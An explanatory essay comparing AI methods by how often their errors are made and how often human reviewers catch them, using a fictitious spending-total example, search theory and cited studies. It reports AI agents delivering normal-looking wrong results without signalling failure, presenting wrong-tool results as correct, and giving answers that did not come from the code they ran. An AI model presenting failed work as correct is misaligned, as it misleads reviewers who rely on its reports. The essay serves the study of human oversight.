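# Fewer errors or more visible errors: choosing AI methods that people can check

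## What it means for an error to be visible

Overseeing an AI system includes checking its output before anyone acts on it. A language model, an AI that writes text and code on request, may summarise a contract or add up a column of figures, and some of its output will be wrong. An organisation can choose methods that make fewer mistakes, or methods whose mistakes a checker is more likely to notice. Often one method does both. The choice is hard when the method that makes fewer mistakes also makes ones that people are less likely to catch, because they look like correct answers.

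### One task, two methods

Suppose an analyst needs to work out what a department spent last year from a table of several thousand payments. Under method A, a language model writes a short program and a computer runs it on the table (a code route). Under method B, the model reads the table and states the total itself (a direct answer). The analyst's firm puts 1,000 such tasks through each method, and reviewers look over every total before it goes into a budget. In this fictitious example, method A gets 100 totals wrong, and the reviewers catch 90 of them. Method B gets 40 wrong, and the reviewers catch 10.

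| | Method A (code route) | Method B (direct answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong totals out of 1,000 (error rate) | 100 (10%) | 40 (4%) |
| Wrong totals that reviewers catch (detection rate) | 90 (90%) | 10 (25%) |
| Wrong totals that pass review (escape rate) | 10 (1%) | 30 (3%) |

The error rate is the share of outputs that are wrong before any review. The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer catches. The escape rate is the share of all outputs that are wrong and pass review. It equals the error rate times one minus the detection rate, which is 0.10 × 0.10 for method A and 0.04 × 0.75 for method B. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026), an essay on how much time AI saves, uses the same formula and writes the detection rate as a function of minutes spent checking.

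Reviewers also raise false alarms, marking correct outputs as wrong. For example, a reviewer might send back an accurate total because it looks too high. A reviewer who rejected everything would catch 100% of errors, so a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate. *EduPanel* (2026) reports both rates for experts who checked an AI judge of teaching videos. They caught 44% of the judge's planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of its correct outputs.

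Without review, method B would be the better choice, with 40 wrong totals in the budget against 100. Method A becomes the better choice with review only because reviewers notice its errors so much more often. There is some reason to expect such a difference, because a program can crash and leaves steps that a reviewer can read and rerun, while a direct answer may be just a number. *ConDABench* (2025), a test of language models on data analysis, warns that a model, unlike a script, may approximate a calculation and get a subtly wrong result. In practice, the model itself sometimes chooses whether to write a program or answer directly. Roig (2025), in *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?*, examined 900 runs by three AI agents, which are models that carry out a task in several steps with software tools. Some tasks asked for the number of customers and their average age from a data file, and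 the agent had to work out that it needed to write code. Across the study, one recurring failure was to infer an answer when a suitable tool was available. The three models date from 2025, so this failure may be rarer now.

### Visible to whom, and after how much checking

An error is visible if a given reviewer, with the checking effort actually spent, notices it before anyone relies on the output. It is silent if the same reviewer, with the same effort, takes the output for correct. Visibility therefore depends on the reviewer and the effort as well as on the error. If method A's program crashes, anyone can see that there is no total. If it runs but adds up the budgeted amounts instead of the payments, a reviewer who reads the code can spot the wrong column name, but one who sees only the total has almost no way to notice the mistake.

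Lijo's essay describes a thought experiment in which only effort varies. Two analysts receive the same AI draft of a one-page brief with figures from three companies' filings. One checks the draft against the filings, finds two wrong figures and finishes in thirty-four minutes. The other reads it, likes it and finishes in six minutes without noticing the same two errors. *Agentic coding without the cloud* (2026) provides a real case. It tested freely downloadable models on preparing data from studies that follow people over years. The weakest model's scripts ran without warnings and produced well-formed variables. Only a cell-by-cell comparison with the correct dataset exposed the errors, and in ordinary work nobody has that dataset.

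Changing the reviewer matters as much. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to a range of AI systems to review. The best system caught 71 errors and the worst caught 30, though Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the best system may also have raised the most of them. Together, the systems caught 93. The seven errors they all missed were places where Litvak had deleted information from a paper.

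Omissions are hard to see because they leave no trace in the output. *From Process to Evidence* (2026) makes this point about legal work. A lawyer can look up a made-up citation because it appears in the draft, but can find a missing controlling precedent only by repeating the research. Similarly, if the spending total leaves out December's payments, a reader can't tell from the number alone.

Running code does not by itself make errors visible, and method A's assumed detection rate of 90% is generous. Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Fail Loudly*, examined 580 runs in which DS-STAR, an agent that writes analysis code and repeatedly checks its own plan, had scored zero. In 405 of them, about 70%, the agent delivered a normal-looking wrong result and reported no failure. One request asked for two top-five rankings side by side. The agent combined the lists without specifying which rows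 belonged together, and the code ran without an error message and produced a tidy table of 25 rows instead of five.

Yan and colleagues count such errors as silent because the system gives no sign of failure, but a reviewer could still notice them. Someone who asked for five rows and received 25 probably would. *MAESTRO* (2026), a test suite for groups of cooperating agents, classes 75% of failures as silent. However, the largest type in its breakdown is missing or underspecified output, which a user who reads the response has a fair chance of noticing. Such figures show how often a system fails to signal an error. Measuring how often people detect errors would require having someone review the output.

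### Abstention, legibility and stated confidence

Abstention is one of three properties that are easy to confuse with visibility. A system abstains when it declines a task or says that it could not complete it. If method B replies that the table mixes euros and dollars without exchange rates, and gives no total, there is no wrong output to catch. The analyst still has no answer, so abstentions need to be counted separately. *AgentAbstain* (2026), a study of whether agents know when not to act, describes agents that did the opposite, using the wrong tool and presenting the result as if it were right. A system can make fewer silent errors without abstaining more often. Yan and colleagues built a system that compares each step of an analysis with what the data contain and sends conflicting steps back to the agent. Over 1,054 tasks, it made 289 silent errors and failed to deliver a result 24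 times, compared with 405 and 84 for DS-STAR.

Legibility is how easily a reviewer can follow an output and judge whether it is correct. It can help make errors visible, but a reviewer may understand every sentence of an explanation and still miss what is wrong with it. Virk and Liu (2025), in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code*, gave ten marketing and sales professionals plain-language accounts of AI analyses and warned them that the AI often made mistakes. In one task, the AI had to estimate sales for prices between $800 and $1,200 but tested only $1,000. Half of the ten noticed the error, compared with eight of nine in a new group for whom the researchers set out the steps separately. In another task, the AI looked for the best level of each sales driver, such as advertising, only within its historical range, and all ten missed the limitation. An error can also be visible when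 the output is hard to understand, as when an analyst can't interpret a crash message but can see that the program failed.

Stated confidence is the system's own estimate of how likely it is to be right. It helps a reviewer only if it tends to be lower on wrong outputs. Ahuja (2026), in *The Checking Problem*, measured this on the kind of document work that financial firms do, using a score that is 1 when confidence perfectly separates right from wrong and 0.5 when it is no better than chance. For summaries of real filings, the average was 0.520. Given one correct and one incorrect claim, a reviewer who trusted the more confident one would choose correctly about 52 times in 100. If method B attached labels such as "95% confident" to its totals, and those labels separated right from wrong no better than this, they would do almost nothing to make the wrong totals visible.

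### Before the harm and after it

It also matters when an error is noticed. If the finance director discovers a wrong total in March, after the board approved the budget in January, the error still counts as an escape, though discovering it helps people fix it and prevent the next one. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) records eight weeks of incidents in a single personal-assistant system. Failures went unnoticed for between 13 hours and 60 days, and were usually discovered when a person read output that the system had already delivered.

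Noticing an error in time is not enough if the reviewer doesn't act on it. The experts in *EduPanel* changed their own ratings in 21% of the instances where the AI judge's output contained a planted error, and in 17% of those where it was correct. That difference is small given how often they had registered disagreement. For the spending totals, "catching" an error has to mean that the reviewer stops the wrong total from going into the budget.

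Pandey and Singh (2026), in *Failure Atlas*, go further and argue that the severity of a failure depends almost entirely on how detectable it is. They study gateways, the software that passes requests on to several AI providers. They reason that loud failures set off alarms and get repaired by engineers, while silent ones persist because nothing prompts anyone to look. This is plausible, but their catalogue has only five entries, and one of the loud failures was still severe. It was a flood of simultaneous retries that made a quarter of requests fail permanently.

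### Stopping, gray failure and fail-plausible

Computer engineers faced a version of this problem long before language models. *Fail-Stop Processors* (Schlichting and Schneider, 1983) describes a processor that halts automatically on any internal failure, before the effects can show outside it. *Byzantine Generals in Action* (Schneider) adds the requirement that other processors can detect the halt. In *Why Do Computers Stop and What Can Be Done About It?*, Gray (1985) applied the idea to software at Tandem Computers, a maker of fault-tolerant machines. A "fail-fast" module routinely checks its inputs, intermediate results and outputs, and if it finds any error, it signals failure and stops.

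Gray separates availability, which is doing the right thing in the time allowed, from reliability, which is not doing the wrong thing. Stopping a module reduces availability but preserves reliability. Tandem's systems lost little availability this way because a spare module took over within seconds. The analyst's firm has no such spare, so when reviewers send back 90 of method A's totals, somebody has to work them out again. The escape rate doesn't include this extra work.

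Stop-on-failure designs work only if the component, or something watching it, can detect the failure. In a gray failure, the watcher cannot. *The Ghost in the Datacenter* (2026) credits Huang and colleagues with defining this as a partial failure that some parts of a system observe while others see good health. AWS's *Gray failures*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, gives an example in which three applications depend on one service, with average response times of 50, 53 and 56 milliseconds. The service raises an alarm if the overall average passes 60. The first application's time then jumps to 70, a 40% slowdown that may be enough to break it, but the overall average rises only to just under 60, so there is no alarm. The failure is visible to the application but not to the monitoring program, which is the reviewer here, so visibility again depends on the reviewer as well as the error.

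Wu proposes the term "fail-plausible" for a kind of failure that language models make possible, in which the system turns an internal error into fluent, false output that fits the context. In the leading example, a fault in one program filled a store of notes with error messages. A language model used to find themes in the notes then wrote an analysis of a "platform crisis" at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and the owner received it as a routine digest. A fail-plausible error goes further than a gray failure because the observer not only gets no warning but also gets a convincing false result. If the table needed for the spending total fails to load, a conventional program will normally stop with an error message, while a model asked for a direct answer might report that the data is missing or might produce a total anyway.

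### Fewer errors, or fewer escapes

People who favour minimising errors can point out that nobody has to catch an error that never happens. Error rates are also easier to establish than detection rates. A firm can measure them on test questions with known answers, but a detection rate depends on who is checking and on which day, and everyday records do not show it. The firm with the spending totals would have records of 90 caught errors for method A and 10 for method B, but without an independent audit it could not say how many errors its reviewers had missed. Ahuja's results also give some support to minimising errors. Of 25 set-ups that did well in a single demonstration but fell short of the standard for real use, 22 failed on accuracy, usually along with something else.

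The case for minimising escapes is that errors do more damage when reviewers miss them. A wrong total that a reviewer catches causes some rework, while one that the reviewer misses ends up in the budget. Ahuja ultimately favours minimising escapes, arguing that an AI workflow's value depends less on how often it is right than on how much of its output people must still check. Lijo also argues that making checking easier improves the quality of finished work, whereas a more accurate model may only speed it up, but concedes that below some error rate checking is no longer worth the time. Below that rate every error escapes, so minimising escapes means minimising errors.

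With the fictitious numbers, the two sides would choose different methods only if reviewers caught more than 70 of method A's 100 errors. If reviewers caught 60, method A would leave 40 wrong totals undetected and method B would leave 30, so both sides would choose B.

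## What models of checking predict

The turning point at 70 caught errors follows from a general condition. If q is a method's error rate and d its detection rate, method A lets fewer errors through than method B when

qA × (1 − dA) < qB × (1 − dB)

Because A makes 2.5 times as many errors as B, it leaves fewer undetected errors only if reviewers miss a share of A's errors that is less than 40% of the share they miss with B. Here, that means missing less than 30% of A's errors.

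This assumes that someone reviews every output. If the firm checks only a random share r of its totals, A's escape rate is 0.10 × (1 − 0.9r) and B's is 0.04 × (1 − 0.25r). The two rates are equal when r is 75%, so a firm that checks a smaller share lets fewer errors through with B.

### The break-even cost of an escaped error

Counting only escaped errors ignores the time spent correcting caught ones. Suppose correcting a caught error takes 10 minutes, dealing with an escaped one takes c minutes, and checking takes equally long under both methods. Over 1,000 tasks, A's errors take 900 + 10c minutes to handle and B's take 100 + 30c. A takes less time if c is more than 40. If c is less than 40, A's 80 extra corrections take longer than dealing with the 20 escapes they prevent.

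Lijo calls this figure the break-even defect cost and calculates it for an experiment in which consultants did a task that researchers had chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes on average, and 84.5% of them got the right answer. Those who had GPT-4 and some instruction in prompting took 26.2 minutes, and 60.0% were right. The AI saved 11.5 minutes per task but added 24.5 wrong answers per 100 tasks, so using it saved time overall only if someone could later catch and undo a wrong answer in less than about 47 minutes. A firm can use this figure without a precise value for c, as long as it knows whether a wrong answer takes more or less than 47 minutes to catch and undo.

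### Checking as a search

So far the detection rates have been fixed, but reviewers catch more errors if they spend longer looking. Lijo models this with search theory. Hong (2026), in *The true detection probability versus the subjective detection probability*, traces search theory to a US Navy research group looking for efficient ways to find enemy submarines in the Second World War. Koopman (1957), in *The Theory of Search*, published a reworked version of material from a confidential Navy report, including how best to distribute a limited amount of searching.

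The U.S. Coast Guard's *The Theory of Search* derives the basic formula from an observer who moves at random over an area containing one motionless target. It divides the observer's path into many short pieces. Each piece covers a small fraction of the area, so the observer has a small chance of passing close enough to detect the target. The chance of missing the target on the whole path is the product of the chances of missing it on each piece, so it shrinks exponentially as the path gets longer.

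In Lijo's version the area is a draft and the target is an error. If there is an error, the chance of finding it within V minutes is

1 − exp(−V/k)

where k is the mean time it takes to find one. A reviewer finds 63% of errors after k minutes, 86% after 2k and 95% after 3k. The more visible an error is, the lower its k.

For the spending totals, suppose k is 1 minute for method A, because the reviewer can read the program, and 5 minutes for method B, because the reviewer has to work through the table. Reviewers would then need 2.3 minutes per total to catch 90% of A's errors, and 1.4 minutes per total to catch 25% of B's.

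### When to stop checking

How long should a reviewer look? Let R be the time it takes to correct a caught error. Finding an error saves c − R minutes, because the firm pays for a correction instead of an escape. The chance of finding one in the next minute is roughly the probability that there is an error the reviewer hasn't found yet, divided by k. Another minute of checking is worthwhile as long as

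(probability of an unfound error) × (c − R) / k > 1

or, equivalently, as long as the probability of an unfound error is above k/(c − R).

Before any checking, the probability of an unfound error is the error rate q. If q is below a threshold of k/(c − R), even the first minute of checking isn't worthwhile, and the reviewer should accept the output unchecked. If q is above the threshold, the reviewer should check until the probability of an unfound error falls to the threshold, which takes k × ln(q / threshold) minutes. Any errors still unfound then escape, so the escape rate equals the threshold.

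When checking is worthwhile, the escape rate therefore depends on k and the stakes but not on the error rate. A reviewer who knows that a method errs more often checks for longer and stops at the same remaining risk. As Lijo puts it, "A better model makes the work faster, not cleaner." For example, suppose an escaped error loses 600 minutes and a correction takes 10. With k at 5 minutes, the reviewer stops checking when the remaining risk falls to 5/590, or 0.85%. If the method's error rate fell from 10% to 1%, the reviewer would save about 11.5 minutes of checking per task, but 0.85% of outputs would still be wrong and pass review.

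With the same stakes, the two methods compare as follows.

| | Method A (code route) | Method B (direct answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 10% | 4% |
| Mean time to find an error (k) | 1 minute | 5 minutes |
| Threshold, and so the escape rate | 0.17% | 0.85% |
| Checking time per task | 4.1 minutes | 7.8 minutes |
| Average correction time per task | 1.0 minute | 0.3 minutes |
| Average cost of escapes per task | 1.0 minute | 5.1 minutes |
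| Total per task | 6.1 minutes | 13.2 minutes |

People would lose less than half as much time per task with A as with B, although A errs two and a half times as often. B would have to cut its error rate from 4% to about 1.03% to match A. Making B's errors easier to find would help more than reducing their number. Halving k to 2.5 minutes would save 4.6 minutes per task and halve the escape rate, while halving the error rate to 2% would save 3.7 minutes and leave the escape rate unchanged.

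The values of k are invented, however, and the result depends heavily on them. If B's errors were as quick to find as A's, B would take 4.6 minutes per task and be the better choice. If finding one of A's errors took more than about 3.1 minutes, A would lose its advantage even if B's k stayed at 5.

### Verifiability and accuracy

*In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) similarly argues that an explanation of AI advice improves a person's decisions only to the extent that it helps the person verify the answer. Its main example is a maze. If an AI says only that there is a way out, a person has to solve the maze to confirm this. If the AI also draws the path, the person can just follow it to check. But a drawn path that runs through a wall doesn't prove that the maze has no way out, because another path may exist.

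They also give an example in which Avery classifies images into 1,000 categories and is right 80% of the time. An AI is right only 10% of the time, but its explanations let Avery tell perfectly when it is right. Avery accepts the AI's correct answers and works out the rest alone, which gives an accuracy of 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.80, or 82%. To gain those two percentage points, Avery has to check every answer and reject nine in ten. If Avery instead accepted every answer from an AI that was right 90% of the time and gave no explanations, the accuracy would be higher. Verifiability helps most when the AI is also right fairly often.

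Fok and Weld support their argument with a table of 29 published comparisons. In the five where the explanation allowed people to verify the answer, the person and the AI together did better than either alone. They also did better together in three of the other 24, but in those three they did so even when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence. This fits the theory well, though Fok and Weld sorted the explanations themselves, after the results had been published.

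*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) gives more direct evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes. In its five experiments, 731 people solved mazes with a simulated AI. Explanations made people less likely to accept wrong answers when the maze was hard, but not when it was easy and solving it took little more effort than checking the explanation. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation was easier to follow and when they earned more for a correct answer. In Lijo's terms, they checked more when k was lower or c was higher. The experiments support the direction of these effects but not the exact formula.

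### Misjudging the error rate

The model assumes that the reviewer knows the error rate. If the reviewer instead thinks the method errs m times less often than it does, they stop checking too early, and m times as many errors escape. Lijo shows that this reduces checking time but adds a net k × (m − 1 − ln m) minutes per task once the escaped errors are counted. The formula applies if the reviewer still does some checking.

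If method A's reviewer underrates the error rate tenfold, A's total loss rises by 6.7 minutes per task, from 6.1 to 12.8. That is still slightly less than the 13.2 minutes for method B with a reviewer who knows the true rate. If B's reviewer makes the same mistake, they believe the error rate is 0.4%, which is below the 0.85% threshold for checking. They stop checking and miss all 40 wrong totals in 1,000, which raises B's loss to 24 minutes per task.

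Overestimating the error rate does less damage. A reviewer who thinks the rate is ten times its true value wastes 1.4 × k minutes per task, or 1.4 minutes for A and 7 for B. The exact losses depend on the exponential curve, but Lijo proves that for any detection curve, a reviewer who trusts a method too much never checks more or lets fewer errors through than one who knows the true rate. A later section covers how people actually behave with reliable systems.

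A firm that wants to stop checking must show that the error rate is below the threshold at which checking stops being worthwhile. If it audits n outputs and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that the error rate is below roughly 3/n. The number of error-free audits it needs is therefore about 3 divided by the threshold, which is 352 for method B and about 1,770 for method A. Method A needs more because its work costs so little to check that its threshold is much lower.

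These audits have to catch the errors that ordinary reviewers miss. If the auditors noticed only 25% of B's errors, as the reviewers did in the original example, the firm would need about 1,400 clean audits to reach the same conclusion. A long record without complaints is even weaker evidence than audits like these.

### When the reviewer doesn't pay for the error

Lijo's reviewer minimises the total time lost, including other people's time, but an employee may not. Suppose an escaped error loses the firm 600 minutes but the analyst who let it through only 60. For the analyst, the threshold for checking method B is then 5/50, or 10%. B errs on only 4% of tasks, so the analyst doesn't check at all. With method A the threshold is 2%, so the analyst still checks, but for 1.6 minutes instead of 4.1. The firm's loss rises to 14.4 minutes per task with A and 24 with B. A still does better, but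 both methods do much worse than they would if the analyst bore the full loss.

*Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) studies this conflict in a more general model. A worker can do a task by hand, give it to an AI and accept the result, or give it to an AI and check the result. The worker chooses the option that is best for them, but the employer gains more than the worker from success and loses more from failure. In the main example, the AI succeeds on 65% of tasks and the worker on 75%.

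A small change in ability can make a worker switch from doing everything by hand to delegating everything to the AI, because the worker's payoff rises or falls in proportion to the share delegated. As a result, a better AI can make the employer worse off. When Huang and colleagues raise the AI's success rate by five percentage points, some workers who are fast at the task but poor at spotting the AI's errors stop working by hand and accept its output unchecked, even though the AI is still less accurate than they are. Time limits can have the same effect, since a worker without time to do the task or check the output properly has little choice but to accept it. Overrating the AI makes the problem worse, while paying workers for observable checking reduces it.

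Huang and colleagues use 38 diagnostic cases from one clinician to show how a firm could estimate the model's quantities. Working alone, the clinician matched the experts on all 14 possible findings in 44.7% of cases. With the AI's help, the clinician did so in 39.5% of cases and took about a third less time. The AI alone did so in 36.8%. In the model, these figures imply that the clinician detected only about 9% of the AI's errors. Huang and colleagues point out that this example illustrates the method and doesn't test the theory.

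### More than one error, and errors nobody can find

Lijo assumes that each draft contains at most one error that matters, but dropping this assumption changes little. Software engineers have long faced the same decision with many errors when they choose how long to test a program before releasing it. *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015) uses a model by Goel and Okumoto in which testers find faults at a rate proportional to the number remaining, which gives the same exponential curve. *Non Homogeneous Poisson Process Model based Optimal Modular Software Testing* (2009) describes the costs engineers consider: fixing a fault during testing, fixing it after release, and each unit of testing time.

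Total cost is lowest if testing stops when the expected number of remaining faults is k/(c − R), where R and c are the costs of fixing a fault before and after release, and testing time is counted in minutes. This is Lijo's threshold, except that it is a number of faults instead of a probability. The number of faults at the start affects how long testing takes but not how many remain when it stops.

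It matters much more that some errors are harder to find than others. Reviewers can't find some errors in the material they have, however long they look, whereas a single value of k implies that they would eventually find any error. For example, reading method A's program won't reveal that December's payments never reached the table. Reviewers will miss these errors in proportion to how often they occur, so the error rate matters again.

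Suppose reviewers could eventually find all of B's errors but not all of A's. If more than about 7% of A's errors were impossible to find, A would let more errors through than B. If more than about 12% were, A would also cost more per task. These are small shares; in Litvak's test with psychology papers, seven of the 100 planted errors were missed by every AI reviewer. But errors that affect both methods equally don't favour either. For example, B's direct answers would also be wrong if December were missing.

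*Verification Allocation in Stylized LLM Agent Pipelines under Hidden Tool Degradation* (2026) reaches a related result for chains of AI agents, in which each agent works from the previous one's output. The checks it models can catch errors an agent inherits but not new ones the agent makes. A stronger check is worthwhile if its extra cost is less than the expected loss from the additional inherited errors it would catch. If most errors are new, even a perfect check of this kind has limited value.

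### Searches that end, and searches in the wrong place

The exponential curve never reaches 100%, because a random search covers some places twice and others not at all. A systematic search can cover the whole area. The U.S. Coast Guard text compares searches with just enough total effort to cover the area once. A random search finds the target 63% of the time. Evenly spaced parallel tracks find it 79% of the time under a standard model of human eyesight, and every time with a perfect sensor. Distractions and navigation errors can make a real search less orderly than its plan.

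A reviewer who compares nine figures with their sources, as in Lijo's own experiment with AI reviewers, is close to the perfect sensor. If each comparison is reliable and the error is equally likely to be anywhere, the reviewer should check either everything or nothing. The escape rate is then either zero or the full error rate, so Lijo's constant escape rate no longer holds. With complete checks, the average task requires 1 minute of corrections with A and 0.4 with B, so A takes less time overall if checking its work is more than 0.6 minutes faster than checking B's. That is likely if the only way to check a direct answer completely is to redo the calculation.

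A reviewer also has to look in the right place. Hong distinguishes the detection probability that searchers expect, based on where they believe the target is, from the true probability, which depends on where it actually is. Suppose method A's reviewer has four minutes and thinks that an error has a 90% chance of being in the program's formulas and a 10% chance of being in its selection of rows. If k is 1 minute for both parts, the best plan given these beliefs is to spend 3.1 minutes on the formulas and 0.9 on the selection. The reviewer expects to catch 92% of errors, but if the errors are all in the selection, the true probability is 59%. Hong proves that the true probability still approaches 100% if the search goes on long enough, but this is of little help to a reviewer who has only four minutes.

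### Errors that the person and the AI both miss

An AI can also serve as a second checker. Radpour (2026) argues in *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* that an AI that spots only 70% of laboratory hazards can still make a laboratory safer. If a researcher spots 80%, the two together miss 6% (0.20 × 0.30), while the researcher alone misses 20%. If the researcher is tired and spots only 50%, adding the AI reduces the share missed from 50% to 15%.

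Multiplying the two miss rates is correct only if the person and the AI miss hazards independently. The joint miss rate for the rested researcher can be as low as zero if the two miss entirely different hazards, or as high as 20% if the AI misses mainly the hazards that the researcher also misses, in which case the AI adds nothing. Radpour acknowledges that errors become correlated when people defer to the AI, and calls this the most dangerous case. Suppose the researcher relaxes when the AI reports no hazard, and then spots only 40% of the hazards that the AI missed. Together they miss 0.30 × 0.60, or 18%, of hazards, so most of the benefit of adding the AI is lost.

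For methods A and B, the detection rate in the escape condition also has to be the share of *that method's* errors that reviewers catch. A firm can't use reviewers' success rate on errors in general for both methods. The method with fewer errors would then always appear better, because the calculation would leave out the difference in visibility.

### False alarms

Lijo's model assumes that there are no false alarms and that every correction is sound. False alarms alone barely change the comparison between A and B. If reviewers reject 10% of correct totals and each rejection takes 10 minutes to resolve, false alarms add about 0.9 minutes per task with A and 1.0 with B.

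The harm is greater if reviewers turn correct answers into wrong ones. *Sherlock* (2025), a study of checks in AI workflows, found that excessive or misapplied checking sometimes reduced accuracy, because redundant checks introduced conflicting judgements. If reviewers introduced errors into one in ten of the correct totals they wrongly rejected, about 0.9% of A's totals would become wrong during review, five times the share of wrong totals that reviewers miss in the basic model. B would have the same problem, so this alone doesn't favour either method. But it makes long checking less attractive, and it would be a disadvantage for A if code gave reviewers more opportunities to object to correct work.

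### When fewer errors is the better choice

B is better when review comes too late, just as it is when there is no review. For example, an AI agent might calculate an amount and immediately make a payment that the firm can't recover. But if a person has to approve each payment first, an error they miss is more expensive because the payment can't be recovered, which strengthens the case for A.

B is also better when little is at stake. With the original detection rates, B took less total time if an escaped error lost less than 40 minutes. If reviewers choose how long to check, and k is 1 minute for A and 5 for B, that threshold rises to about 107 minutes. At that level B's totals aren't worth checking, so B saves the checking time and has fewer errors to correct.

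Finally, B is better if its error rate is low enough. Suppose it errs on 0.5% of tasks and we again count each escaped error as a loss of 600 minutes. The error rate is below B's threshold, so reviewers accept every total, and the average loss is 3 minutes per task, compared with 6.1 for A. But B lets through 5 wrong totals in 1,000, while A lets through fewer than 2. A firm that chooses B for its lower average loss therefore has to be confident that 600 minutes covers the harm an escaped error can do.

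## Comparisons of written code with direct answers

The comparison of methods A and B assumed that reviewers catch 90% of the wrong totals a program produces and 25% of those a model states directly. Those rates are invented, so it matters whether reviewers catch errors in real programs that often.

### Why code might expose errors

One reason to expect code to help is that a program can crash. For example, it will normally stop with an error message if it tries to add a cell containing "n/a" to the other amounts.

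The analyst can also run the program on a case with a known answer, such as last year's payments, whose total the auditors have confirmed. If the program gets that total right, this is evidence that the new total is also right, because the same instructions produced both. Asking a model to state last year's total directly is a weaker test, because it may not add up this year's payments in the same way.

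A reviewer can also read the program. *Will Code Remain a Relevant User Interface for End-User Programming* (Sarkar, 2023) makes this case for people who write formulas or scripts for their own work, such as spreadsheet users. Someone who sees that a formula uses the SUM function trusts the addition, because a company like Microsoft wrote and checked the function, and only has to check which cells were chosen. An off-by-one error, such as a formula that stops one row too early, may be much easier to find in the code than in a conversation with the model.

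In one of Sarkar's examples, a model had to work out from a table how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won, but it wrote a line of code that counted the games the city had hosted. The code ran and returned a number. A reader could spot the mistake by seeing "Host City" in the code where "Winner" should be, but couldn't detect it from the number alone.

Sarkar also gives reasons for doubt. People without training already find code hard to read and debug, and they often accept incorrect code if it gets them part of the way. Even an obvious error may leave them stuck. In *What It Wants Me To Say* (2023), spreadsheet users typed requests in plain English and saw the results but not the logic behind them. One request to "add space flight and space walks" produced two new columns that multiplied numbers of missions by hours. Participants who got such results struggled to guess the cause, and on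 average they reworded a request only twice before giving up. *Plans Work in Mysterious Ways* (2026) suggests that showing spreadsheet users a plan before the AI starts work may make its output easier to verify.

People may not want code in the first place. *The dilemma of the direct answer* (2021) describes a trade-off in web search, where users seem to prefer engines that state an answer over those that list sources, but the convenience has greater drawbacks than they might expect. Sarkar sees a similar trade-off in programming. For a one-off job such as cleaning up a column of dates, an AI can change the data itself without writing a script. This saves the user time, but they then have to verify the changes without any steps to inspect.

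### Which route makes fewer errors

If writing code also led to far fewer errors than answering directly, it would matter less that people can check the code. In *Steering Large Language Models Between Code Execution and Textual Reasoning*, Chen, Jhamtani and colleagues (2024) compared the two methods on 14 tasks that a program can solve. They told six models to answer either only in text or only in code, and ran the code. Each task had more than 300 trials, but one model, o1-preview, did only five of the tasks.

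To average across tasks, Chen and colleagues expressed each score as a percentage of the best score that any method achieved on that task. Code averaged 77.2% and text 73.9%. Code was ahead for all six models, but by only 0.4 points for GPT-4o, whose results varied widely by task.

| Task (GPT-4o) | Correct in text | Correct in code |
|---|---|---|
| Multiplying numbers | 38% | 100% |
| Planning a robot's path | 44% | 71% |
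| Working out dates | 88% | 64% |
| Logical deduction | 91% | 79% |
| Combining numbers to make 24 | 23% | 5% |

GPT-4o did better in text than in code on nine of the 14 tasks. Chen and colleagues give several reasons why code sometimes does worse. Some tasks need a complicated program, and writing in code seems to restrict the model's reasoning on tasks like working out dates. Models also write programs that don't do the computation needed to solve the task. To make 24 from four numbers, a good program tries every arrangement of numbers and operations. GPT-4o-mini instead wrote a program that checked whether a single guess came to 24, so running it could reject a bad guess but not find a better one.

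In another task, GPT-4o's program went into an infinite loop, while its text answer was partly right. This single example shows the difference in visibility that method A relies on, because a program that never finishes has obviously failed, while someone could easily accept a partly right plan as correct.

Models that could either answer in text or run code sometimes picked the wrong method. GPT-4o multiplied small numbers in text and very large ones in code, and got both right. It made mistakes on numbers in between, where it still used text but needed code. The smaller models GPT-4o-mini and GPT-3.5 switched to code at lower numbers and made no mistakes.

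These models are now more than two years old, so their scores are a poor guide to how often current models make mistakes. The reasons code and text scored differently may still apply. The strongest model in the experiment, o1-preview, gained the most from code, averaging 93 with code and 82 with text on its five tasks. A model can gain more from code as it gets better at programming, but it also needs code less as its reasoning in text improves.

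More recent work shows direct reasoning catching up on at least one kind of problem. *Large Language Models Imitate Logical Reasoning, but at what Cost?* (2025) tested models on logic questions in December 2023, August 2024 and June 2025. Without special instructions, the 2023 models usually wrote only "True" or "False". By 2025, reasoning models were writing more than a thousand tokens (words or parts of words) in most conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 scored close to perfect, as did small models that used Z3, a program for solving logic problems. The small models with Z3 also beat DeepSeek, a larger model that anyone can download, while using about 20% as much computation.

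If both methods get nearly everything right, the choice between them depends more on cost and on how visible their errors are. But short logic questions are an easy case for direct reasoning. Tables with thousands of rows are harder, and *ExpliCIT-QA* (2025) argues for using code there because the computer does the arithmetic and the model doesn't have to take in the whole table at once. That is a good argument for using code for the spending totals, though it doesn't show how large the difference in errors is.

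A reviewer also needs to know that the answer came from the code. *Teaching Language Models to Think in Code* (2026) measured how often a model's final answer to a maths problem appeared in the output of any program it had run. For several models that mix code with written reasoning, a large fraction of the answers did not, so checking the programs would not have verified those answers. The paper's proposed system removes the written reasoning between programs, so that the answer has to come from running the code. An analyst can more simply compare the total in the model's reply with the one the program printed.

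### Solvers and abstention

Solvers such as Z3 are the clearest example of how a formal method can turn an error into an abstention. A solver works out what follows from statements in formal logic. Suppose a firm requires two signatures on any payment above €10,000, and someone asks whether a certain payment complied. A language model translates the rule and the facts into formulas, and the solver checks whether they imply that the payment complied, imply that it didn't, or imply neither.

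If the model writes a malformed formula, the solver rejects it. If the model omits the number of signatures, the solver can't derive either conclusion, and the system can report this instead of guessing. A model that reasons in prose can also detect that a fact is missing, but it can give an answer without doing so.

However, the solver can't check whether the model translated the rule correctly. If the model writes "at least €10,000" instead of "above €10,000", the solver will report that a payment of exactly €10,000 with one signature broke the rule. Every step of its proof will be valid, which may make the wrong answer more convincing.

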